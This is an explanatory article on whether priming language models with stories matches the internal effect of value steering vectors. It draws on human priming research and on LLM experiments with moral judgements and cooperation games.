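# Priming as a test of steering vectors for values in language models

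## Two ways to change a model's behaviour, and what "the same direction" means

Priming and activation steering both change how a language model behaves without retraining it. A language model reads a text and computes how likely each possible next word is, using billions of fixed numbers called weights. In priming, the experimenter puts some material, such as a story about neighbours who help each other, before a task and leaves the task itself unchanged. In steering, the experimenter leaves the text unchanged and adds a list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's intermediate results while it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the run to a path, where a prompt changes the starting point and steering deflects the path along the way.

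Priming and steering can each make a model more generous. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say in the matter. Suppose a model gives more than it otherwise would, once after a friendly story and once with no story but a "generosity" vector added inside it. Published studies have found similar effects with each method. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) had four copies of Llama 3.1 70B play a public goods game after reading a story. Each copy received ten tokens a round and could contribute some to a pot, which grew by half and was then split equally, so each token contributed returned only 0.375 of a token to the contributor. The copies contributed more after stories about teamwork than after nonsense stories. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) added an altruism vector, without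 a story, to Qwen 2.5-7B, a model about a tenth the size. Its average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 to as much as $55.

These two experiments cannot show whether the two methods had the same internal effect, because they used different models and different games. Equal gifts from a single model would not show this either, since similar outputs can come from different internal computations. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes this point about comparing models with people, and it applies just as well to two runs of one model. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, came closer to a fair comparison by using both prompts and vectors to induce emotions in one small model. They found that sadness increased giving, but the prompt led the model to write calmly about the emotion in its reasoning, while the vector gave its written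 reasoning an emotional tone.

### Activations and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an early model used in some of the first steering experiments, each activation has 1,600 numbers and there are 48 layers. Each layer computes an update from the activations and adds it to them. Part of this computation is attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last word of a game's question can reflect a story several hundred words earlier. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

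A story can therefore influence the answer only by changing the model's activations, so we expect a prime to have some internal effect. We need evidence to tell whether that effect is in the same direction as a given steering vector.

Geometrically, a list of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to such lines, so that moving an activation one way along the line strengthens the concept and moving it the other way weakens it. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker version, that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work, even if the hypothesis does not hold for every concept, layer or model.

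The projection of an activation h onto a direction measures how far h lies along it. It is the dot product h·u, where u is a vector of length one pointing in that direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains how a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that few are active at once, by letting their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes cross-talk, where one concept affects the projection onto another's direction. If the directions for warmth and generosity have a dot product of 0.3, a text with warmth at strength 5 and no generosity still registers 1.5 on the generosity direction. A friendly story could well produce such a reading.

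### Building, adding and removing a vector

The usual recipe for a steering vector is the difference in means. Collect texts that carry the concept and texts that do not, run the model on all of them, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

v = (mean of h over texts with the concept) − (mean of h over texts without it)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average and keeps every average difference, so if the generous texts are also longer or more cheerful, v will also reflect length and cheerfulness. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the method, needed only a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Sun and Zhang averaged over many more. They took 50 moral dilemmas, put five altruistic and five non-altruistic prefixes in front of each, had a second model rate the answers from 0 to 100,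 and kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

Steering then replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

h' = h + m·v

where m sets the dose and a negative m pushes away from the concept. The layers above carry on from the altered activation as if they had received it in the ordinary way. Sun and Zhang intervened at layer 20 of 28 and tried values of m from −5 to 5, with less and less coherent text towards both ends.

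Ablation does the reverse and takes out whatever the activation has along the direction:

h' = h − (h·u)u

For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the projection of h onto u is 3, and ablation leaves (0, 4), the part of h at right angles to u. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) extends both operations to several directions at once, for behaviours that one direction does not capture.

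Zero has no special status on this scale, however. An ordinary, neutral text might sit at 1, in which case ablation pushes the model below normal and does more than undo the story. The formula that Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, use for directions avoids this by setting the projection to any chosen value q:

h' = h + (q − h·u)u

When q = 0, this is ablation. When q is taken from a run on neutral text, this removes only the shift that the story caused.

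Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the method as overwriting some activations during one run with activations stored from an earlier run on a different input. It takes three runs. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model first completes a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is ("Paris"), then one about the Colosseum ("Rome"). The third run repeats the Colosseum sentence, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough of the difference to change the outcome. For priming, the first run would contain the friendly story and the second a neutral text. Patching doesn't require knowing in advance which direction matters, because it copies the whole activation. A successful patch therefore shows where the story's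 influence passes, but not whether it runs along v.

### Primes, role instructions and demonstrations

The literature uses the word "priming" for at least three kinds of context, and they differ in what they tell the model.

A prime, in the strict sense, brings a concept to mind without saying how to act. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) has two examples for cooperation, which are sentences alluding to "unity" before a public goods game and the label "Teamwork Game" for the game. The sentences are the purer case, because the model may also take the label as information about what sort of game it is playing. Measuring a prime's effect requires a neutral control, a preface of similar length and form that lacks the concept. Otherwise, the effect of the concept can't be separated from the effect of having any preface.

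A role instruction tells the model what to be or what to do. *IDEEA* (2026) lists weak and strong versions for the Dictator Game. The weak one asks the model to imagine being "a social-welfare-oriented person". The strong one reads "Imagine that you prioritize maximizing the total payoff for everyone". This comes close to telling the model the answer, so *IDEEA* treats results from such prompts as an artificial upper bound. A role instruction can also be very short. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only one word of the prompt, using either "generous" or "selfish".

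A demonstration is a worked example whose answer shows the behaviour the model should continue. For cooperation, it could be a finished round of the public goods game in which a player with ten tokens contributes all ten. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies context and steering side by side, using up to 128 demonstrations in a row as the context.

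All three may lead to the same generous choice, but a model can reach it in different ways. It can satisfy a role instruction by working out what the user wants, and a demonstration by repeating the number ten. A prime contains no order to obey or answer to copy, though a model might still guess from a friendly story what the experimenter hopes to see. There is also some direct evidence that instructions and demonstrations work differently inside the model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the two on the same simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They identified the 20 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that mattered most for each method, and found only four to seven in common, depending on the model. Their tasks did not involve values and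 they did not test primes, so the finding is more a reason for caution than a measurement of how much the three methods differ.

The caution applies to much of what is called priming. Großmann and colleagues introduced each story with the words "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story", which is close to an instruction. The "in-context priming" of Tak and colleagues tells the model to simulate a feeling. The altruism vector of Sun and Zhang and the generosity vector of Zhang and colleagues also come from contrasts between role instructions. Such a vector may contain something like "comply with a request to be generous" along with generosity, and a story that makes no request might not affect that part.

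### What behaviour alone can reveal

Behavioural interpretability means changing a system's input in controlled ways and inferring its internal organisation from how the output changes. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes it as observing a model's predictions on carefully constructed stimuli, without access to the internals. The method therefore works on any model you can query. Steering and patching require the weights, and most of that work uses small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

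Priming fits the method well. If a story about sailors sharing water makes a model give more in a money game, and the two texts share hardly any words, the link between them must be something more general than vocabulary. If the same story also makes the model more lenient towards a broken promise but leaves its choices between lotteries unchanged, this pattern is evidence about which things the model treats as related. The strength of this evidence depends on which rival explanations the experimenter has excluded, as Jumelet observes of similar tests for grammar. Behavioural results can suggest that a shared representation exists, but they cannot identify its layer or direction.

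### Four claims

"The prime and the vector use the same direction" can mean any of four things, and they call for different evidence.

1. Read-out: the prime moves activations along v. The average projection on v's direction is higher after the prime than after the neutral control.
2. Sufficiency: adding v without the prime reproduces the prime's effect on behaviour.
3. Necessity: removing v's component while the prime is present weakens the prime's effect.
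4. Equivalence: prime and vector match across tasks, doses and side effects.

Read-out is the easiest to satisfy. If the experimenter computes v from the same primed and neutral texts that they then measure, it is satisfied trivially, because the average projections must differ by (mean with − mean without)·u. This equals v·u, the length of v, which is positive whatever the texts were about. The measurement is informative only on new texts, and even then cross-talk may explain the difference. The difference also doesn't show that the model uses the shift. Jumelet warns that a concept one can decode from a model's activations may play no part in its predictions.

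Sufficiency comes in degrees. If a story raises the average gift from $10 to $50, and v raises it from $10 to $40 with a neutral preface in place of the story, then v reproduces three quarters of the effect. The dose matters a great deal, because a large enough push can cause reactions that no ordinary text would. Che and Li therefore distinguish control, the ability to change behaviour at some dose, from sufficiency, which they test only at values that occur on natural inputs. They found a feature that strongly steered a model towards declining questions when they pushed it past its natural range, but had hardly any effect within that range. A fair test for a prime uses the dose that raises the projection as much as the story did.

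Necessity can fail even when both read-out and sufficiency hold, and an invented example shows how. Let a be the projection on v's direction and b the projection on another direction at right angles to it. The neutral control leaves both at 0, and the story raises both to 2. Later layers then set the gift by one of four rules:

| Gift in dollars | Neutral control | Story | Story, a set to 0 | Control, a set to 2 |
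|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 20 × the larger of a and b | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 + 20 × b | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 + 20 × the smaller of a and b | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 + 20 × a | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

Read-out holds in every row because the story always moves a from 0 to 2, and the story's effect on the gift is always $40. Under the first rule, v can produce the whole effect by itself, but removing it changes nothing because b carries the same information. Under the second, v does not contribute to the effect. Under the third, v is necessary but not sufficient. The fourth is the only rule under which v is both necessary and sufficient.

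The first pattern can easily occur in real models. *Many Are My Names* (2026), on the personas that models adopt, notes that a model attends to the same information at more than one token, so a behaviour removed at one position comes back from another. Ablation then understates the direction's effect. Che and Li tested how models represent whether a name is familiar. In a Llama model, putting the natural value in had a strong effect and taking it out had a weak one, while in a Gemma model the reverse was true. The four claims are thus progressively more demanding, but the first three do not imply one another. Sufficiency does not even imply read-out, since a vector may increase gifts through a pathway that the story does not affect.

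If a story and a steering vector are equivalent, their effects should match well beyond the one task on which the experimenter tuned the vector. Strengthening the story should change behaviour along the same curve as increasing m. Both should affect the same other games and leave the same unrelated tasks unchanged. They should also have the same side effects, but a large m can have effects that a story would probably not cause. Sun and Zhang saw stated reasons that no longer matched choices, and some answers that switched between English and Chinese.

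Even a perfect match in behaviour would not identify v uniquely. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically distinct vectors produce the same outputs, including vectors made by adding components at right angles to the original, and that changing the prompts did not distinguish them. A vector that passed every behavioural comparison with a prime would be an adequate substitute for it, but another vector with a somewhat different direction might pass them too.

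## Priming experiments on people

Psychologists used priming to study mental representations long before language models existed. In 1971, Meyer and Schvaneveldt asked people to judge whether a string of letters was a word. People recognised "nurse" faster just after responding to "doctor" than just after responding to "table", probably because memory links "nurse" to "doctor" by meaning or association.

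Branigan and Pickering (2017) describe the inference in general terms in *An experimental approach to linguistic representation*. People first meet one of two stimuli, B or C, and then respond to a third, A. If B changes the response to A more than C does, the representation of A has more in common with that of B than with that of C. The strength of this inference depends on the choice of C. To study generosity, B might be a story about sailors sharing water, C a story of the same length about sailors mending a sail, and A a money game. If the first story is also more cheerful than the second, cheerfulness could explain any larger gifts in the game.

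Finding no priming between A and B is much weaker evidence than finding it. Branigan and Pickering note that the response may come too long after the prime, or that the task may be too hard for the person (young children cannot always produce a complex sentence whose structure they know). In either case, A and B may still share a representation.

### Reusing sentence structure

The method has worked best for grammar. In 1986 the psychologist Kathryn Bock had people repeat a sentence and then describe an unrelated picture, in what they were told was a memory test. They were more likely to describe the picture in the passive, as in "The church is being struck by lightning", after repeating "The referee was punched by one of the fans" than after repeating "One of the fans punched the referee". Psychologists call this structural priming. It also affects whether people say "The girl brought a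 ball to the monkey" (a prepositional sentence) or "The girl brought the monkey a ball" (a double-object sentence). *The Effects of Animacy and Syntax on Priming* reports that Bock recorded 23% more prepositional descriptions after prepositional primes and 22% more double-object descriptions after double-object primes.

Later experiments ruled out other explanations. The effect does not depend on repeating the word "to", because "The secretary baked the cake for her boss" also makes people more likely to say "The girl is handing a paintbrush to the man". Meaning cannot fully explain the effect either, since both forms describe the same picture. To control for rhythm, Bock and Loebell (1990) compared two sentences with the same rhythm but different grammar. "Susan brought a book to Stella" primed the paintbrush sentence, but "Susan brought a book to study" did not.

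Shared words still make the effect larger. *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence* describes an experiment in which people completed one sentence fragment and then another, "The patient showed…". The first fragment influenced the second far more when it also contained "showed" than when it contained "gave". *Existential priming in L2 Chinese* (2026) adds that repeated words and similar events can produce what looks like structural priming. A story full of the words "give" and "share" would have the same problem if it came before a game that uses those words.

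Some researchers doubt that structural priming reveals representations as directly as Branigan and Pickering believe. Meyer (2017), in *Structural priming is not a Royal Road to representations*, doubts that it gives direct evidence about what memory stores. Martin, Huettig and Nieuwland (2017), in *Can structural priming answer the important questions about language?*, object that priming draws on implicit memory, which may differ from what people use while they speak or listen. Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg (2017), in *Priming is swell but its far from simple*, consider priming useful but find its results too varied to support Branigan and Pickering's particular theory. Branigan and Pickering (2017) defended the method's versatility in their reply, *Structural priming and the representation of language*. The objections weaken detailed theories of grammar more than they weaken the modest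 claim that two sentences with different words have something abstract in common. Priming experiments on language models need only the modest claim, because researchers can then look for the shared part directly.

### Hostile sentences and the Donald vignette

Social priming applies the same inference to concepts such as hostility, but its record is much worse. In 1979, Srull and Wyer had people make 30 sentences from scrambled words. The sentences described hostile acts in 24 cases for one group and 6 for the other. Everyone then read a vignette about a man named Donald, whose behaviour was ambiguously hostile, and rated his character. The first group rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. Srull and Wyer wrote that such effects were sometimes detectable after 24 hours, and dozens of later studies built on their method.

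In the *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018), 26 laboratories repeated the experiment using a preregistered plan that Wyer had helped develop. The difference fell from about 3 points to 0.07, and only one laboratory found a significant effect. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) excluded zero in the predicted direction for one outcome and ran from −0.18 to 0.01 for another.

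Critics could still attribute the replication's result to its setting. Srull and Wyer had tested people in a laboratory in groups of four to eight, while the replication tested at least 50 at a time in lecture halls, a change Wyer had said might matter. The vignette was also about 40 years old. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021) reports a second study designed to meet these objections. It ran in quiet rooms at 29 laboratories, with one additional online sample. All the laboratories used the 2018 materials for the close replication. For the conceptual replication, each wrote its own vignettes and short phrases, such as "hit his face" or "wash the clothes", and tested them on local participants first. The control groups now saw no hostile sentences, which should have made any effect larger.

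The table gives effects as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| | Close replication | Conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,123 | 2,579 |
| Participants after exclusions | 1,402 | 1,641 |
| Outcome | Average rating of the man as hostile, unfriendly and dislikable | Trait ratings chosen by each laboratory |
| Effect (d) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
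| 95% confidence interval | −0.04 to 0.22 | −0.04 to 0.15 |

Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. In the close replication, the difference was 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 11. McCarthy and colleagues also included two positive controls, which are effects so well established that a sound experiment should find them. Men reported being about 8 cm taller than women, and people who called reading a hobby reported reading more books. Careless data collection is therefore unlikely to explain the absence of a priming effect.

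McCarthy and colleagues excluded people who skipped part of the task, failed an attention check or suspected that the sentences had influenced their ratings. In the close replication this removed 38% of the hostile group but only 30% of the control group. This is a weakness of the study, because the people who remained may no longer have been comparable. However, the researchers tried 15 ways of applying the exclusion rules, including no exclusions, and found no effect with any of them. The data rule out an effect of d = 0.35 in both replications, but in the close replication they do not rule out a small effect of d = 0.15.

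### Why structural priming has held up better

A 2004 meta-analysis by DeCoster and Claypool supports social priming. It combined studies of how primes affect judgements of people and found an average d of 0.35, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.41. But a meta-analysis can only average the results that researchers report, and positive results are easier to publish. The multi-laboratory projects avoided this problem by counting every laboratory's result, so their estimates deserve more trust.

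Defenders also argue that social priming depends on moderators, conditions that strengthen or weaken it, so a replication may fail only because the conditions were wrong. McCarthy and colleagues tried several of the proposed conditions, including quiet rooms, unsuspecting participants and locally written materials, and none restored the effect. They do not claim to have refuted every form of hostile priming. They suspect that any real effect fades very quickly, and that detecting it would take many trials with a measurement right after each prime.

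Structural priming experiments often have this form. Each person sees many primes and describes a picture after each one, which averages out much of the noise. The person also chooses between just two ways of saying the same thing, whereas a rating of Donald depends on the rater's standards, mood and reading of the story. Structural priming can survive several unrelated sentences between prime and picture, and it builds up over repeated trials, as *TelePriming sentence production in aphasia* reports. Tooley and Brehm (2025), in *Putting the prime in priming*, list replications in bilinguals, children, people with amnesia and collections of natural text.

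A single rating per person makes small effects very expensive to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 12.4 / d²

people. With d = 0.35 this is about 100 per group, which an ordinary laboratory can manage. With d = 0.09 it is about 1,500.

People have a general concept of hostility that covers both a punch and a rude remark, whether or not a scrambled-sentence task affects a rating they give a minute later. Similarly, a model may have a direction for hostility even if a hostile story fails to change its behaviour.

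### The name of a game

The result on cooperation is more robust, but its interpretation is less clear. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) changed only the name of the game, in one experiment with American students and another with Israeli pilots. According to *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, the students were more than twice as likely to cooperate in the "Community Game" as in the "Wall Street Game". The players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate.

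Kay and Ross (2003) and Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), both cited in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, found the same kind of effect. That paper also cites a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more in "international negotiations" than in "economic bargaining". *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports the opposite effect, with higher contributions under the Wall Street name, in a game where players moved one after the other over several rounds.

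The word "community" in the game's name may make people more cooperative by changing what they expect of each other, rather than by activating a concept of cooperation. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose also that one player values mutual cooperation as if it were worth an extra $4, and thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is worth 7p to her and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), so she cooperates when p is above one third. If the name raises her estimate of p from 0.25 to 0.5, she switches from defecting to cooperating without becoming more generous.

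Ellingsen and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the effect of the name disappeared when the players moved in sequence, and also when only one of them controlled her own move. If the name had increased the desire to cooperate, it should have worked in those versions too. The reversed result also fits this explanation, because the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for players' beliefs. *Investigating Dishonesty* reports that Dreber and colleagues found no effect of framing in the Dictator Game, where the recipient makes no decision for the giver to predict. It also reports that Chang and colleagues did find an effect when they described the dictator's choice as a tax, so expectations probably don't explain every framing effect. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) found that both preferences and beliefs predicted contributions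 to a public good, with mixed results for framing itself.

In a language model, a game's name could move activations along a direction for "the other player will cooperate" without moving them along a direction for generosity. Experimenters can separate the two effects by using the Dictator Game, where the other player makes no choice, or by also asking the model what it expects the other player to do.

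### Design rules that carry over to models

A failed replication in people does not predict a failure in a model. People skim, get distracted and forget, while a model processes every word of the prime and can still draw on all of it when it answers. An experimenter can also rerun a model on the same text with only the prime changed and read off the probability of each answer, which makes it easy to measure effects far too small for a psychology laboratory to detect. A prime that works on a model is not evidence for the original finding about people.

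Even with exact reruns, an experiment needs a good neutral control. The best example to follow is "Susan brought a book to study", which matched the working prime in nearly everything except the grammar under test. An experiment also needs several independently written primes for each concept, because running one story a thousand times gives a precise estimate of that story's effect but no evidence about other stories with the same theme. The analysis should treat the prime as the unit of analysis, much as McCarthy and colleagues combined results across laboratories that had each written their own phrases.

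Because models are easy to test, registering the outcome measure in advance matters even more than it does with people. An experimenter who tries 20 unrelated tasks, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Positive controls are as useful with models as with people. If the plain instruction "be generous" does not make a model give more, something is wrong with the game or the scoring, and a null result for a story is little evidence that the story has no effect.

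The number of hostile sentences should vary too. Srull and Wyer compared 6 with 24, and McCarthy and colleagues compared none with 24. An experimenter could give a model 0, 6, 12, 18 or 24 and compare the resulting curve with the one produced by increasing the strength of a steering vector.

Finally, a model may infer what the experimenter wants. McCarthy and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, whether the tasks were related, and how much the sentences had influenced them. An experimenter can ask a model such questions in separate runs before the main experiment and replace any prime that reveals the purpose. This avoids the uneven exclusions that weakened the human study, although a model may still respond to the purpose even if it fails to name it.

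## Priming cooperation and moral judgement in language models

Researchers have primed language models with stories, pictures and single words before moral questions and money games, and recorded only the models' answers. Most of these experiments found an effect, but its cause is much harder to establish because many of them had no neutral control. They compared the prime with no text at all or with a prime of the opposite kind.

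### Unpleasant stories before clear-cut choices

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative exception. It uses 30 short stories and 30 photographs as "moral distractors", with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative items. The researchers took the stories from a database in which readers had rated each one's pleasantness from 1 to 9. They dropped stories with a moral and stories about extreme events, such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They rewrote the rest in the second person. In one positive story, you make breakfast on a Saturday and settle down with the newspaper. In a neutral one, you brush the hairspray out of your hair after a party. In a negative one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station.

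None of these stories contains instructions on how to act, so they are primes in the strict sense. However, they evoke pleasantness or unpleasantness rather than cooperation or hostility.

Each story came before a moral question, with the word "Later" between them. The first questions came from MoralChoice, a benchmark in which the model picks one of two actions. In 687 of its scenarios, one action is plainly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. Shaw and colleagues read the probability of each answer from the model's output and averaged it over both orders of the options. The table gives the average probability of the right action, in per cent.

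| Model | No story | Positive story | Neutral story | Negative story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 |

A negative story lowers Llama's figure by 30 percentage points compared with no story. A neutral story, such as one about hairbrushing, lowers it by 21 points, and a pleasant story lowers it by 22. About 70% of the apparent effect of unpleasantness therefore comes from having any story at all. Only the 9-point difference between the negative and neutral stories is evidence of priming, although the full 30-point drop should concern anyone who deploys Llama. Any story may lower the figure because Llama loses track of the question after a long, unrelated narrative, or because it treats the story as part of the scenario.

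In the other three models, a neutral story changes almost nothing, so the two comparisons give nearly the same result. A negative story lowers their probability of choosing the right action by 1 to 3.4 percentage points relative to a neutral one. These effects look tiny partly because the models were already so close to 100%. Qwen's probability of choosing the wrong action rises almost fourfold, from 1.2% after a neutral story to 4.6% after a negative one. Llama's rises by about a third, from 25% to 34%, which is a larger change in percentage points but a smaller relative one. After correcting for the number of tests, Shaw and colleagues found a significant difference between negative and neutral stories for Qwen and, barely, for Llama. The differences for Gemma and GPT-4.1 could be due to chance.

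The paper also reports mean magnitudes, which are much larger than the net changes. The net change is the average of all the changes, so increases and decreases cancel out. The mean magnitude is the average size of the changes, whatever their direction. If a story moves one answer from 50% to 70% and another from 50% to 30%, the net change is zero and the mean magnitude is 20 points.

MoralChoice has another 680 scenarios in which both actions break some moral rule, such as deciding whether to assist a relative's suicide. The mean magnitude of the shift in answers to these was between 10 and 21 points, depending on the model, but neutral stories moved the answers about as much as emotional ones did. Qwen's answers moved 20.2 points after neutral stories and 20.4 after negative ones, and GPT-4.1's moved 10.2 and 11.4. The models' answers to hard dilemmas are evidently unstable, and almost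 any preface will shift them, so these results are not evidence that the emotional content matters. The magnitudes differ significantly from zero, but any instability would make their average positive because magnitudes cannot be negative.

### Harsher verdicts on other people

The neutral control has the opposite effect on a second benchmark, Norm Bank, which contains short descriptions of everyday behaviour. Shaw and colleagues asked the models whether the behaviour in each of 500 descriptions was good, acceptable or wrong. The table gives the average probability of "wrong", in per cent.

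| Model | No story | Positive story | Neutral story | Negative story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.3 | 33.8 | 46.7 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 86.5 |

A negative story raises Gemma's figure by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 compared with a neutral one. In the other models the rise over a neutral story is between 24 and 38 points, and it is significant in all four. Averaged over the models, all ten negative stories made "wrong" more likely and nine of the ten positive stories made it less likely, so the result does not depend on one odd story. This is the best behavioural evidence so far that the content of an irrelevant prime, and not just its presence, can change a model's moral judgement.

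Because the situations happen to other people, Shaw and colleagues moved the stories to the system prompt, where a developer normally tells a model how to behave. This is a weakness, because a model may treat an unpleasant scene there as a hint about how to judge. Gemma's 99.7% is also suspicious, since it means that the model called almost everything wrong, including behaviour it would otherwise have called good. It may have been judging the people in the stories, such as the drunk man at the station, instead of the behaviour it was asked about. Two further tests would help: putting the same stories in the user's message, and asking for a verdict on something without moral content, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

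The same stories had less consistent effects on 250 posts from the Reddit forum r/AITA, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Qwen blamed the poster with a probability of 63% after a neutral story and 37% after a negative one. Negative stories therefore made Qwen harsher on Norm Bank but more lenient here, which a general tendency to condemn cannot explain. This may be because the forum's "not at fault" verdict also blames the other party, and the negative stories turned Qwen against that person. The other three models showed no comparable shift.

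Photographs had weaker effects than stories. Shaw and colleagues tested them only on MoralChoice, with three models that accept images. In the clear-cut scenarios, an unpleasant photograph, such as one of garbage, lowered the probability of the right action by 0.5 to 1.4 points compared with a neutral photograph. The drop was significant in all three models.

### Emotions that belong to the scenario

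Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, put the emotion inside the moral scenario. For instance, they added "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to the start of a sentence about buying a puppy from a breeder. They then asked seven models to rate how acceptable each action was from 1 to 7. On 4,678 situations about which people disagree, Qwen3 8B's ratings shifted most, rising by an average of 1.21 points for positive emotions and falling by 1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. On a second set of 1,008 claims about what a person deserves, the emotion led a model to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no systematic shift.

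These emotion words add a fact about the person whose action the model is judging, so they are not primes. Some of the sentences begin with "Out of" and the emotion, which gives the person's motive. The results for individual emotions suggest that the models took such facts into account. Remorse made actions more acceptable and relief made them less acceptable, which is the reverse of what we would expect if pleasant words simply raised ratings and unpleasant words lowered them. The results make sense if the model is judging character. Someone who feels remorse has at least noticed that something may be wrong, while someone who is relieved to have cut off a daughter's internet access may seem callous.

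An emotion can also affect judgement when nobody in the scenario feels it. Tak and colleagues found that steering a model towards disgust reliably made it condemn the behaviour in short moral stories more strongly. Unpleasant stories also led to harsher verdicts on Norm Bank, but a description of a drunk man's smell and a disgust vector could easily have this effect through different mechanisms.

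### Model size, tuning, warnings and reasoning

Shaw and colleagues repeated the clear-cut MoralChoice test with other models and settings, varying one feature of the experiment at a time. Negative stories lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points in the four main models, but by more in some of the others. In Gemma 3 27B the probability was 98.8% after a neutral story and 87.9% after a negative one, a fall of 11 points. In Gemma 3 1B it fell by 14 points, from 90.7% to 77.1%. The 4-billion-parameter version fell by only 2 points, so larger models are not necessarily steadier. The smallest Gemma, with 270 million parameters, stayed at about 50% with any story or none, but since it could not do the task even without a story, this is not evidence that it resists priming.

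The results for Llama suggest that the effect of adding a story and the effect of the story's content have different origins. Instruction tuning trains a model that only continues text to follow requests. Before this training, Llama 3.2 3B chose the right action with a probability of 72% without a story, 71% after a neutral one and 67% after a negative one. The 21-point drop after a neutral story therefore appears only in the tuned version. The further drop from a neutral story to a negative one appears in both versions, at 4 points before tuning and 9 after.

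Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant circumstances made little difference. The gap between neutral and negative stories shrank from 9 points to 8 in Llama and grew from 2 to 3 in Gemma. Letting Qwen reason before answering did not help either, although the researchers tested this on only two stories per scenario. In its reasoning after a story about a dirty roommate, Qwen wrote that the user might be "in a bad mood" and that this might affect the user's decision. It was treating the story as information about the person whose choice it had to predict. A model can predict how an irritated person would act without being in anything like an irritated state.

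### Teamwork, taxation and shared stories

The studies of cooperation use primes closer to the concept that a generosity or cooperation vector should capture. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* reports experiments in which four copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played a public goods game with $20 each and a pot that grew by 60%. In ten games, two of the four players first read three phrases about unity, "we are family", "mine is also yours" and "caring for each other". The other two read three phrases labelled "proportionality", including "I want to profit". The players who read the unity phrases contributed about 65% of their money on average, and the other two contributed about 30%.

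The name of the game had a similar effect. Players contributed more than 60% in the "Teamwork Game" and less than 40% in the "Taxation Game". The gap was smaller in the human experiment that the researchers were copying, where the figures were 60% and 40%.

Neither experiment had a neutral condition, so neither can show on its own whether one prime raised contributions or the other lowered them. In a different experiment in the same paper, players with the same $20, the same rules and private contributions, but no prime, gave about 35%. If that figure carries over, the phrases about unity raised contributions by about 30 points and the phrases about profit lowered them by only about 5. A test with a neutral preface would still be needed to show how much of the 30 points came from unity.

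The phrases are mostly primes, but some also resemble instructions or goals. "We are family" names no action, while "Mine is also yours" is close to an instruction about what to do with $20. "I want to profit" appears in a player's private biography, where it could be read as that player's goal.

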